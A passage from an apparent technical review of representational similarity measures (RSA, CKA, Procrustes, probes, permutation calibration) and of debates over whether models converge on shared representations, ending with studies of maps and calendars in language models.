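| Procrustes distance (0 is best) | 0.32 | 1.13 | The same, after centring and scaling |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (*k* = 1) | 0.75 | 0.50 | Anything that keeps each item's nearest neighbours |
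| Linear probe (share of variance) | 0.99 | at least 0.99 | Extra units; stretching or skewing the axes, if there is no weight penalty |

A layer can therefore contain a perfectly readable map while its distances mostly reflect something else. But if the distances in the layer are exactly proportional to those on a map, the vectors are the map, apart from a shift, a rotation or reflection, and a change of scale, so a probe can recover the coordinates. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a theoretical paper on when networks that solve the same hard task must resemble each other, reports a similar asymmetry between two networks. Even if one network's activity can be predicted linearly from the other's, a high RSA score is not guaranteed.

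### CKA as an average over probes

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) establishes a precise connection between the two approaches. For any property *z* of the items, one can find the best linear readout of *z* from each of two systems, then measure how far the two sets of predictions agree by multiplying them item by item and adding up the products. This agreement is then averaged over all possible properties, treating the values of *z* as uncorrelated random numbers with equal variance. If the only penalty on the readouts is for the size of their weights, the average agreement, scaled to run from 0 to 1, equals linear CKA.

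Different penalties give other familiar measures. Penalizing the size of the predictions but not the weights gives a score based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older technique that finds the weighted sums of units in each system that correlate best with each other. Stretching or skewing the axes does not change the CCA score. This is also a weakness, because any two layers with more units than there are items get a perfect score if their vectors are varied enough.

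A correspondence test uses the map's coordinates as one of the two systems. A high CKA score then means that properties that are easy to read from the map also tend to be easy to read from the layer, and that the readings agree. A probe tests one property chosen in advance, so it can fail when the CKA score is high or succeed when the score is low, as it does for the capital.

Harvey and colleagues also proved that when two suitably scaled systems are close by Procrustes distance, their readouts must be close on average too. The reverse holds only when the difference between the systems lies in a few dimensions. If the difference spreads over many, the readouts can agree fairly well while the arrangements differ a lot.

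### Why a few directions can decide the score

The capital unit shows one way a single direction can dominate a squared distance. With a range of 10, it contributes up to 100, while the two original units together contribute at most 20. Real networks have such units too. In vectors from the language model BERT, a few dimensions often have much higher averages and variances than the rest, which distorts cosine similarity. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes a study in which Timkey and van Schijndel rescaled every dimension to the same average and variance, after which similarities between words agreed better with human judgments. Rescaling also amplifies units that carry mostly noise, so the survey warns against doing it without knowledge of the particular layer.

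A dominant direction can also raise a score. The *principal components* of an arrangement are its directions of greatest spread, ordered so that the first has the most variance, the second has the most of what remains, and so on. Harvey and colleagues' result helps explain how CKA weights them. When the penalty is on the weights alone, the best readout scales a pattern along component *i* by that component's variance, $\lambda_i$. Comparing two systems multiplies two such readouts, so the component counts in proportion to $\lambda_i^2$.

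Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived what follows from this. If we replace component *k* with random noise of the same variance and compare the result with the original, then approximately

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Normalized Bures similarity, a rescaled version of Procrustes distance, uses the same formula without the squares. Suppose a country is three times as long from north to south as it is wide, so that latitude has nine times the variance of longitude. A model that gets every city's latitude right but places the longitudes at random has a CKA of about 81/82, or 0.99, which is higher than the score for the four cities on the railway. Its Procrustes distance is about 0.45, which is worse than theirs. The two measures therefore rank the models in opposite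 order, and a researcher who saw only the CKA score might well conclude that the model had learned the country's whole geography.

Cloos and colleagues found the same effect in brain recordings from monkeys. They adjusted random numbers step by step to raise their similarity score against the recordings. As the score rose, they checked how well a decoder could recover details of the animal's task, such as whether it had to attend to the colour or the motion of some dots. In one dataset, the decoder still recovered these details less well from synthetic data with a CKA close to 1 than from the recordings, because the optimisation had captured the largest components first and the smaller ones held some of the information. Optimising Procrustes-based scores captured the small components much earlier.

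CKA's insensitivity also appears in trained networks. The survey reports that Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from networks' activation vectors, and CKA still indicated high similarity after accuracy had dropped by more than 15 percent. But *Contravariance Theory* proves that a nearly perfect CKA guarantees a correspondingly good Procrustes fit after rescaling. The problem is with scores that are high but short of perfect, and nearly all real scores are in that range.

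### Do the measures agree in practice?

According to the survey, different measures can give "materially different results" for the same pair of models. To find out which measures to trust, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. Two groups have built such cases in different ways.

Klabunde and colleagues ran six tests of 24 similarity measures on networks for images, language and graphs (data made of linked nodes). In two tests, a good measure had to score networks as less similar the more their accuracy or individual predictions differed. In three others, the researchers trained groups of networks differently, for example on correct labels and on random ones, and a good measure had to score networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. In the sixth, it had to score neighbouring layers of a network as more similar than distant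 ones.

No measure ranked first in every test. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models. The Jaccard version of nearest neighbours, which few researchers use, did best on images, and RSA did not stand out in general. Results varied even for a single image network, ResNet18. RSA almost perfectly separated groups of networks trained with different amounts of image alteration, scoring 0.98 where 1 is perfect, while a Procrustes measure scored 0.71. When the groups differed in how many of their labels were random, CKA scored 1.00 and RSA 0.75.

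Data preparation mattered as much as the choice of formula. The benchmark includes two Procrustes measures that differ only in whether they scale each table to the same overall size. On BERT networks trained with true or random labels, the scaled version scored 0.49 and the unscaled version 0.86. The overall size of the vectors apparently carried information about the training, which scaling removed.

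Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, evaluated RSA more favorably. They sorted 35 image networks, all trained on the same photographs, into families by architecture and training method. For each measure, they calculated the difference between the average similarity within and across families, then divided it by the typical spread of the scores. RSA scored highest at 3.95, followed by CKA at 3.91, Procrustes alignment at 2.96, prediction of one network from another by unrestricted linear weights at 2.09, and two forms of CCA at 1.55 and 1.02. Among the methods that fit one network to another, those that allowed more freedom in the fit separated the families less well. They saw the same pattern when they used the measures to distinguish regions of the human visual cortex.

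The two studies set different standards, so they conflict less than they seem to. Wu and colleagues rewarded measures that detect differences in how networks were built and trained, and those differences seem to show up strongly in distances. Klabunde and colleagues also tested whether a measure tracks differences in what networks predict. On that test, RSA was the best choice for graph networks, but other measures did better for image and language models. Neither study compared a network with a map or a taxonomy. They show which measures are sensitive to differences between networks, but the measure that best tells network families apart need not be the best for judging whether a layer matches a map of France.

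The measures do sometimes agree. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of brain scans, repeated an RSA analysis with CKA. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.91 across brain regions, although CKA gave relatively higher scores to a high-level visual region and lower ones to early visual areas, where the information spreads over more dimensions. Replacing Pearson's correlation with Spearman's barely changed the scores (correlation 0.99). In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), which compares image networks, CKA and Spearman RSA agreed only moderately. The choice of measure seems to matter more for some data than for others, and a researcher can't tell how much without trying several.

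There is also no general threshold for a good score. Cloos and colleagues looked for the score at which synthetic data carried most of the task information in the recordings. For a single dataset, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on which of six measures they used. With one Procrustes-based measure, 0.5 was enough for one dataset, but another needed 0.8. A score near 1 can mislead even for a single pair of vectors, since two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still 18 degrees apart. So it makes little sense to say that a model with an RSA score of 0.6 matches the world less well than one with a CKA score of 0.8.

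Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, require only that a measure comparing two distance matrices reach its maximum when the matrices are identical and not depend on their scale. Many measures meet both conditions, so the choice has to depend on the claim being tested. RSA with Pearson's correlation most directly tests the claim that a model's distances follow distances in kilometres. Spearman's correlation suits the weaker claim that the two sets of distances have the same order. Nearest neighbours are enough for a claim about which cities the model groups together, and a probe is enough for the claim that someone could recover the cities' coordinates. Running the other measures as well takes little extra work, and the capital example suggests why it helps. A good probe result with a poor RSA score indicates that the layer contains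 the map but also contains a stronger signal.

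## Could a high score be an artefact of the measurement?

The four cities on the railway matched the toy layer with a Spearman correlation of 0.83. To see how easily chance could produce that score, we can shuffle the city names among the layer's four points and compute the correlation again. There are 24 possible labellings, and the true one scores highest. The next best, which swaps A and B, reaches 0.71, the worst gets −0.54, and the average over all 24 is zero. If the layer had nothing to do with the railway, each labelling would be equally likely to score highest, so the true one would have a 1 in 24 chance of doing so. That probability, about 0.042, is the p-value, and four items can't give a smaller one however good the match is. Ten items have more than 3.6 million labellings, so in practice a computer tries a few hundred or a few thousand at random.

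The procedure is a *permutation test*. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) describes the version Mantel published in 1967 for comparing two distance tables. He multiplied each entry of one table by the matching entry of the other and added up the products. He then repeatedly shuffled the items of one table and recomputed the sum, to see how often it was at least as large as the original. Using the correlation instead of the sum gives the same p-value, because shuffling the items doesn't change the average or the spread of the distances.

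A textbook table for correlations would give a different answer. For six independent observations, the chance of a correlation of 0.83 or more is 0.029, because 21 of the 720 ways to shuffle six numbers score that high. But the six distances come from only four cities, and only 24 of the 720 shuffles correspond to relabelling the cities. This difference matters more in larger tests. A hundred cities have 4,950 distances, and a textbook test that treated these as independent observations would find a correlation of 0.03 significant. The distances aren't independent, because each city appears in 99 of them, and shuffling whole cities accounts for this.

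### Wide layers score high by chance

Spearman's correlation averages zero over the 24 labellings, but not every measure does. Linear CKA, which gave the four cities a score of 0.96, averages 0.36 when we shuffle their names. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) proved in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the average score for shuffled names rises with the number of units in the layers.

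Take two tables of random numbers that have nothing to do with each other. Both have *n* rows, one for each item, and they have $d_x$ and $d_y$ columns, one for each unit. Any unit in the first table will vary together with any unit in the second to some small extent, purely by accident. If the units have an average of zero and a variance of one, the expected square of that accidental covariance is 1/(*n* − 1). The top half of the CKA formula adds up these squares over all pairs of units, so its expected value is

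$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

Gröger and colleagues call this the null interaction energy. For 1,000 items and two layers of 768 units, a common width, it is about 590. The bottom half of the formula measures how strongly each table's units vary on their own and with one another. For normally distributed random numbers this comes to about 1,359, of which 768 comes from the variances and roughly 591 from accidental covariances. Two tables of such numbers therefore have a CKA of about 590/1,359, or 0.43. With 100 items, the CKA would be 0.88.

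Correspondence tests usually suffer less from this than comparisons between two networks. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all shuffles:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_x\,\mathrm{PR}_y}}{n-1}$$

PR is the *participation ratio*, which counts how many directions share the variance. It is 1 if all the points lie on a line, and about 434 for each of the two noise tables above. A map has only two coordinates, so its participation ratio is at most 2. So a noise layer of 768 units would score about 0.03 against a map of 1,000 cities, but still about 0.13 against a map of 100 cities.

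The baseline for nearest-neighbour overlap hardly depends on width. If the two tables are unrelated, each of an item's *k* nearest neighbours in one table has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being among its *k* nearest neighbours in the other, so the expected overlap is the same fraction. For ten neighbours among 1,000 items, that is about 0.01. For the four cities, the baseline is a third and the score is 0.75.

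Gröger and colleagues found in simulations that RSA also stays near zero for random data. In a space with many random dimensions, every item is about equally far from all the others and close only to itself. CKA counts each item's similarity to itself, so any two such spaces agree to some degree. RSA leaves out these self-comparisons and subtracts the average distance, which removes most of that agreement. But this protection depends on the design of the test, and it failed for the water words of Cowley and colleagues, where many steps shared an endpoint.

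Width also inflates scores when two layers do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues constructed pairs of layers with a fixed true CKA below 1 and proved that the measured value approaches 1 as the layers get wider while the number of items stays the same. They then tested trained image networks from two families on the same 1,024 pictures. The correction a pair of layers needed grew with their combined width (correlation 0.88).

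### The best layer of many

Testing every layer and reporting only the best result makes it more likely that a high score is due to chance. Suppose a network has 20 layers and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by accident. If the layers were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real figure is lower, but it still grows with the number of layers.

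Comparisons between two models are more prone to inflated scores, since researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and keep the best score. A model with 12 layers and one with 32 have 384 pairs. Gröger and colleagues proved that the expected best score among *M* unrelated pairs can exceed the ordinary chance score by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$. Going from 20 pairs to 400 raises this limit by only 41%, but the increase adds to the effect of width, and large models tend to be both wider and deeper than small ones. A chart of best scores against model size can therefore slope upwards even when the models have nothing in common.

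The same reasoning applies to any choice a researcher makes after seeing the scores, such as which token's vector or which distance measure to use.

### Calibration, step by step

Gröger and colleagues deal with both problems by working out what the whole analysis would produce if the items had no connection:

1. Compute the score exactly as you will report it. If you will report the best of 384 layer pairs, that is the number to use.
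2. Shuffle the items of one system, with the same shuffle for all its layers, and repeat the entire analysis, including the search for the best pair. Do this at least 200 times.
3. Put the true score in a list with the shuffled ones, sort the list, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ.
4. Rescale the true score *s* so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

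$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

The p-value is the share of scores in the list that are at least as high as the true one, counting the true one. For the four cities, we can use all 24 labellings instead of random shuffles. The threshold is the 23rd score in the sorted list, 0.71, so the calibrated score is (0.83 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or 0.40.

The order of calibrating scores and searching for the best layer pair matters. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of models filled with random numbers, with 2 to 128 layers each. The best raw CKA rose with the number of layers, as expected. The best score also rose when they calibrated each layer pair separately and then picked the highest. The inflation disappeared only when they shuffled first and searched for the best pair within each shuffle.

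A permutation test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, any item could swap labels with any other. Gröger and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when items come in groups. For example, a layer might separate fifty French cities from fifty Japanese ones but scatter the cities at random within each country. Its distances would still match the real distances better than they would after nearly any shuffle of the city names, because the real distances vary mostly according to whether two cities are in the same country. A test of whether the layer contains a map of France should shuffle names only within each country.

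### The argument from agreement

Gröger and colleagues developed their calibration to re-examine the Platonic representation hypothesis. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, 2026). The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that images, texts and sounds correspond to the shadows.

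*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two of several suggested reasons why models might converge as they grow and improve. One is that the usual training method favours simple representations that generalise well, and there may be few of those. The other is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so models trained on more tasks have less room to differ.

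Correspondence tests lack an agreed reference matrix for many subjects, such as the similarities among emotions or legal concepts. If the hypothesis were true, and capable models agreed because they all approximate the world, a researcher could use their agreement as the reference.

The evidence came from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures. Huh and colleagues ran the pictures through an image network and the captions through a language model, then measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both. More capable language models had more neighbours in common with the image networks, even though no language model had received a picture. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured an overlap of only 0.135 for one such pair of models, where chance is 0.01 and complete agreement is 1.

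### What calibration left of the evidence

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with three families of language models and five families of image networks, 204 pairs in all. For each measure, they computed the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the image networks, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
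|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA corrected for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours (*k* = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKA restricted to shared neighbours (*k* = 10) | 0.87 | 0.87 |

After calibration, measures of the whole arrangement showed little or no increase in similarity as models improved, while neighbour-based measures kept their upward trend. Global similarity was still above chance for all 204 pairs (p < 0.05), so it wasn't all noise. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that responds only to the exact distances between very close items, and found no agreement above chance for most pairs. So the models' representations match in which items are neighbours, but not in how close those neighbours are.

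They therefore proposed the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, the hypothesis that networks converge to "shared local neighborhood relationships". This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, which implies it, because two models with identical distances must also have identical neighbours. Comparisons of video networks with language models gave a similar result, though the trend in shared neighbours was clear only for the larger video networks.

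Shi and colleagues doubt that calibration has ruled out global convergence, because of how it handles the search for the best layer pair. The chance level of CKA differs between pairs, and the pair with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold for the best score, even if the actual score came from a different pair. If that highest chance level grows faster with model size than the similarity does, calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either halfway up the models or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. Their objection explains the second row of the table less well than the first, because the corrected CKA has a chance level of zero at every layer pair and its trend vanished too.

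Researchers also disagree about whether the surviving similarity is really local. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons changed two things at once, because nearest neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items, known as a minimum spanning tree, and counts how many links the two models share. For the four cities, both the railway and the layer give the links A–B, B–C and C–D, a perfect score, even though the distances disagree about C and D. Across image and language models, the number of shared links also increased with capability after calibration. This trend flattened when the lengths of the links had to agree as well, and the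 trend for nearest neighbours flattened under the equivalent requirement.

This would extend the convergence beyond local neighbourhoods, but less than it first appears. Shi and colleagues proved that a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In the image and language models they studied, these links made up about 88% of those the two trees shared. The trees shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that the number of these increased with model size.

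### More pictures, less agreement

A nearest neighbour among 1,024 pictures may not be very near. If the set contains one car and a thousand other things, a picture of a second car will have the first as its neighbour in almost any sensible model. Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the 1,024 queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. The overlap between an image network and a language model collapsed:

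| | Among 1,024 items | Among 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Single nearest neighbour | 0.058 | 0.001 |

With more candidates, each model found better neighbours, but the two models chose different ones. For a photograph of a car, the image network might reasonably pick a car in the same pose, and the language model a caption about the same make of car.

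Overlap might fall for any two models as a collection grows, so Koepke and colleagues also compared models of the same kind. Pairs of language models and pairs of image networks kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the drop was specific to comparisons between pictures and text. When they replaced the Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words, the scores for those comparisons were higher overall but still fell as the collection grew.

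The overlap stays stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, at one per hundred items, which is almost exactly the original proportion of ten among 1,024. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to scale, because ten neighbours in a larger collection lie closer to the query and so test finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues give a similar explanation but go further. They conclude that the models agree on broad categories, and that nothing in the data shows the agreement on finer detail that full convergence would require. Models of the same kind do agree on much of the finer detail, which supports this conclusion.

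A further test used photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into a thousand categories. Agreement between image and language models was 51–58% of the agreement among image networks when measured by RSA, and 83–92% when measured by CKA. As in the example of the long, thin country, CKA gives most weight to the directions of greatest variance. For one image network and one language model, the RSA score peaked at 0.75 when the researchers kept only the top three directions in each, and fell to 0.55 when they added the rest. Those further directions aren't noise, because the ordering within categories is very similar among language models, and also among image networks. But it differs between the two kinds of model, which Koepke and colleagues compare to the overlapping *Umwelten* of different animals.

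They also checked whether the original trend had continued, by fitting a line to 19 language models from the 2024 study and using it to predict how well 36 newer ones would agree with image networks. On two benchmarks close to next-word prediction, the line still had some predictive value ($R^2$ of 0.30 and 0.49). On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, it did worse than guessing the newer models' average, with $R^2$ between −0.58 and −1.75. Agreement had levelled off as the models improved. The comparison held the image networks fixed, so it doesn't show what would happen if both sides improved together.

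The measurement can also make agreement look too low, because a picture can have many good captions and a caption can fit many pictures. When Koepke and colleagues gave each caption up to twelve generated images, the overlap of ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012, mainly because an image's closest neighbours were now other images of the same caption. CKA and RSA hardly changed. A low neighbour score on such data is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

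### Agreement from a common source

Even a perfectly calibrated agreement between two models is only indirect evidence about the world, and the reasoning works better in one direction than in the other. Suppose two models each match the same reference matrix with a correlation of *r*. Their correlation with each other must then be at least

$$2r^2-1.$$

If two models both match the reference at 0.9, they must agree with each other at 0.62 or more. Disagreement can therefore show that at least one of them departs from the reference. The ImageNet pair with an RSA score of 0.55 can't both match any single reference matrix better than 0.88. Agreement doesn't show that either model matches the world, since two models can agree perfectly with each other and have no correlation with it.

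Agreement between two systems is weaker evidence about the world if it could have come from a shared source. Two newspapers that print the same story don't confirm each other if both copied it from one agency. Much of the training data for today's networks comes from the same internet, and Koepke and colleagues say they would expect such overlapping data to produce broad agreement on categories. An image network and a language model could both have learned categories that people had already made, and Bosch and colleagues suspect something similar of networks and brains.

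*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) has a small result that points the same way. Concepts from the same topic formed clear clusters in three of the four language models it tested, but true synonyms in different wording did so in only one, a Mistral model. Words on the same topic tend to appear in the same texts, while grouping disguised synonyms requires more than co-occurrence. The paper concludes that for most of its models the agreement was closer to shared training-data statistics than to an abstraction independent of architecture, but treats the question as open.

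A shared training objective can have the same effect. The best recent evidence for convergence comes from *world models*, programs that predict the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained world models for five simulated tasks, including steering through a maze, pushing a block and moving a rope. Each model received its images through one of several fixed image networks, which had been trained in quite different ways. Li and colleagues compared the models' nearest neighbours with those of the model that planned best.

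After the first round of training, most predictors agreed less than the image networks feeding them. By the tenth round their agreement had often risen again, but the predictors had not generally become more like their own image networks, so they hadn't simply copied a similarity that was already there. The scores were also averaged over layers, which avoids picking the best-scoring layer.

The researchers then cut the six-layer predictors in half and joined the first half of one to the second half of another, training only small connecting pieces. In the maze, the joined predictors still succeeded in 72–90% of attempts. In a harder task with a wall, two combinations succeeded in more than 60% of attempts, but the two whose first half came from the weakest of the three predictors succeeded in 2% and 0%. This kind of test is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it checks whether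 one model can use another's representation.

Not all the predictors converged. Those that received pictures from a ResNet, an older design based on convolutions, stayed far from the others. Li and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but the ResNet predictors also planned worst in four of the five tasks, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of architecture from that of quality. Longer training didn't steadily increase agreement.

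All the predictors had the same design and objective, and learned from the same simulated environments. Li and colleagues expected the shared objective to make them converge, and the results fit that expectation. But the results don't show whether the predictors agree because each has found the structure of its environment or because the same training pushes similar networks towards the same solution. In a simulated maze both may well be true, because predicting what happens next requires some record of where the walls are. This is less clear for a language model, whose objective is to predict text.

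Shi and colleagues analysed an idealised version of contrastive learning, a method that trains a network to place paired observations, such as an image and its caption, close together. In their model, how often two observations are paired, compared with chance, determines how similar they should be. They proved that two learners with different contrastive objectives rank distances in the same order, but the distances themselves differ. With enough data, such learners agree on neighbours while their CKA stays below 1, which resembles what Gröger and colleagues found. The shared order comes from the pairings in the training data, so it reflects the world as far as those pairings do. It also reflects any habits of photographers, such as rarely photographing whales next to dogs.

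Philosophers and theorists have also objected that the Platonic hypothesis doesn't make clear what the models are converging to, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on this. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* argues that representations can't converge to the underlying reality as Huh and colleagues describe it, because they describe it with a probability distribution over events, which is not itself a representation. Knowledge of the distribution could be a representation, but Huh and colleagues don't discuss that possibility. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a rule for what a representation is about, the hypothesis may mistake spurious correlations for genuine representation. It recommends examining how models use their representations in particular tasks.

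A researcher who has a reference matrix can test a rival explanation with the *partial Mantel test*, which Smouse and colleagues introduced in 1986. It measures the correlation between two distance tables after allowing for a third, and uses the same shuffling as the ordinary Mantel test. The third table could hold distances computed from how often pairs of city names appear together in text. If a language model's distances still correlate with distances in kilometres after this adjustment, that table doesn't account for the match, though a better table of co-occurrences might.

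## Do language models mirror space and time, or only the statistics of text about them?

Places and dates are a good subject for that comparison because few people dispute where a city is, and word statistics can be counted in any large body of text. In the best-known attempt to find places and dates inside a language model, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark wanted to "extract an actual map of the world" from models trained only to predict the next piece of text.

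### A map inside Llama-2

They collected about 187,000 names of places and of people, works and events with dates. They ran each name through a language model and saved the activation vector for its last token at every layer. Their main models were Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They also tested six smaller Pythia models.

Gurnee and Tegmark then used ridge regression to train linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or dates, from the vectors. They did not train the language models any further, so only the probes learned from the dataset. The table gives the share of variance (R²) that the probes explained for names left out of their training, at a layer 60% of the way through the model.

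| Names | Number | Llama-2, 7 billion | Llama-2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines (2010–2020) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

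Probe accuracy rose over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, probably because its training text was about seven times as long. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered accuracy. Nonlinear probes did hardly better than linear ones.

Gurnee and Tegmark noted that these scores could mislead. Suppose a layer records only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could learn to map each direction to the coordinates of that country's centre, and so place every city roughly correctly even though the model did not represent where the countries are.

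Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. They scored each place by its *proximity error*, the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average error was 0.07 when the probe had seen other places in the same country and 0.16 when it hadn't. The probes tended to put left-out countries in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real map, because the model might instead have features for regions that cross national borders.

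They also found single units that track location or date. When they held one such unit in the smallest Llama-2 at different values, the model's predictions for the decade of a famous song, film and book changed. Williams describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues pushed a city's vector away from the coordinates a probe assigned to it. The models then became worse at naming the city's country. Both results suggest that the models use something along these directions, but a layer that stored only country membership could also produce the second result.

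### The first objections

In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the results but rejected the conclusion. He argued that Dallas and Austin both turn up in sentences about Texas, and that correlating where cities are with what people write about them "is no substitute for a map". The published plot placed a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus consulted, doubted that the model would use those positions if asked for a distance. He also noted that longitude in the plot ran from −180 to 180 degrees with nothing to show that the two ends meet.

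The longitude objection applies to the probe more than to the model. Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe to output those numbers, so it would have produced a straight scale whatever the vectors contained. The probe may place cities in the ocean for a similar reason, since a linear fit that can't separate two continents well will put some places between them. Davis's question about use is harder to dismiss, and probe scores can't settle it.

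Marcus was also right that the finding had precedents. In *Language encodes geographical information* (2009), Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan computed similarities between fifty American cities from newspaper text and placed the cities on a plane so that the distances fitted the similarities. The positions correlated with the real longitudes and latitudes. Simply counting how often the names appeared together gave the same result. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti and colleagues, 2022) points out that the text gave only relative positions, so the map could equally have had north and south reversed. RSA also ignores this difference.

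In 2012 Louwerse and Nick Benesh recovered the layout of Middle-earth by counting words in *The Lord of the Rings*. Gurnee and Tegmark replied that such earlier work covered at most a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. That is a fair point about accuracy, but it doesn't explain why counting words produces a map at all.

### How word counts make circles, curves and sheets

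Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, answer that question with a proof. They start from a table of co-occurrence statistics, built from the probability $P_{ij}$ of finding words *i* and *j* together in a short window of text. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, this would equal $P_iP_j$, the product of their separate probabilities. The table holds the difference, scaled by the average of the two:

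$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

Unrelated words get 0, words that appear together three times as often as chance get 1, and words that never meet get −2.

A *word embedding* model, such as word2vec, gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Karkada and other colleagues had shown earlier that such models learn vectors whose dot products reproduce this table as closely as the number of dimensions allows. If there are enough dimensions and the table has no negative eigenvalues, $w_i\cdot w_j=M_{ij}$ exactly. Real tables have negative eigenvalues, but the paper proves a version of the result that allows for them.

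The key assumption is *translation symmetry*. It means that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are, so March and May appear together as often, relative to chance, as September and November do. Writing *s* for the number of months between them, $M_{ij}=C(s)$. The squared distance between two vectors is then

$$\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2=w_i\cdot w_i+w_j\cdot w_j-2\,w_i\cdot w_j=2\,C(0)-2\,C(s).$$

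If months appear together less often the further apart they are, *C* falls as *s* grows, and the distance between the vectors rises. The order of distances between the vectors then perfectly matches the order of distances in the calendar, even though we used only word counts.

To find the shape as well, we need the principal components of the vectors. For a table like this one, they come from its eigenvectors, which are patterns of twelve values, one per month, that the table rescales without changing their form. Try a wave that completes *k* cycles in a year. Multiplying it by the table gives, with $s=j-i$,

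$$\sum_j C(j-i)\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{12}=\left[\sum_s C(s)\cos\frac{2\pi ks}{12}\right]\cos\frac{2\pi ki}{12}.$$

The sine terms cancel because *C* is the same forwards and backwards. The wave comes out as it went in, multiplied by the number in brackets, which is its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. A sine wave with the same number of cycles has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs, and these are the *Fourier modes* of the table. For *k* from 1 to 5, each pair gives month *m* two coordinates:

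$$\sqrt{\lambda_k/6}\,\left(\cos\frac{2\pi km}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi km}{12}\right)$$

The slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue when *C* falls off smoothly, as it roughly does in real text. Neighbouring months have similar values on a slow wave, so their contributions add up, while on a fast wave they partly cancel. The leading pair has *k* = 1, and it puts the twelve months at equal steps around a circle. The straight-line distance between two months on a circle of radius 1 is $2\sin(\pi s/12)$:

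| Months apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, in radii | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.93 | 2.00 |

A correspondence test can compare distances on this circle with the number of months between each pair. Over the 66 pairs, Spearman's correlation is exactly 1 and Pearson's is 0.97. Randomly shuffling the month names would match that score about once in twenty million tries. Chance can't explain the result, but the vectors contain only a summary of which words appear together. In a partial Mantel test, controlling for distances computed from the same co-occurrence counts would leave no correlation.

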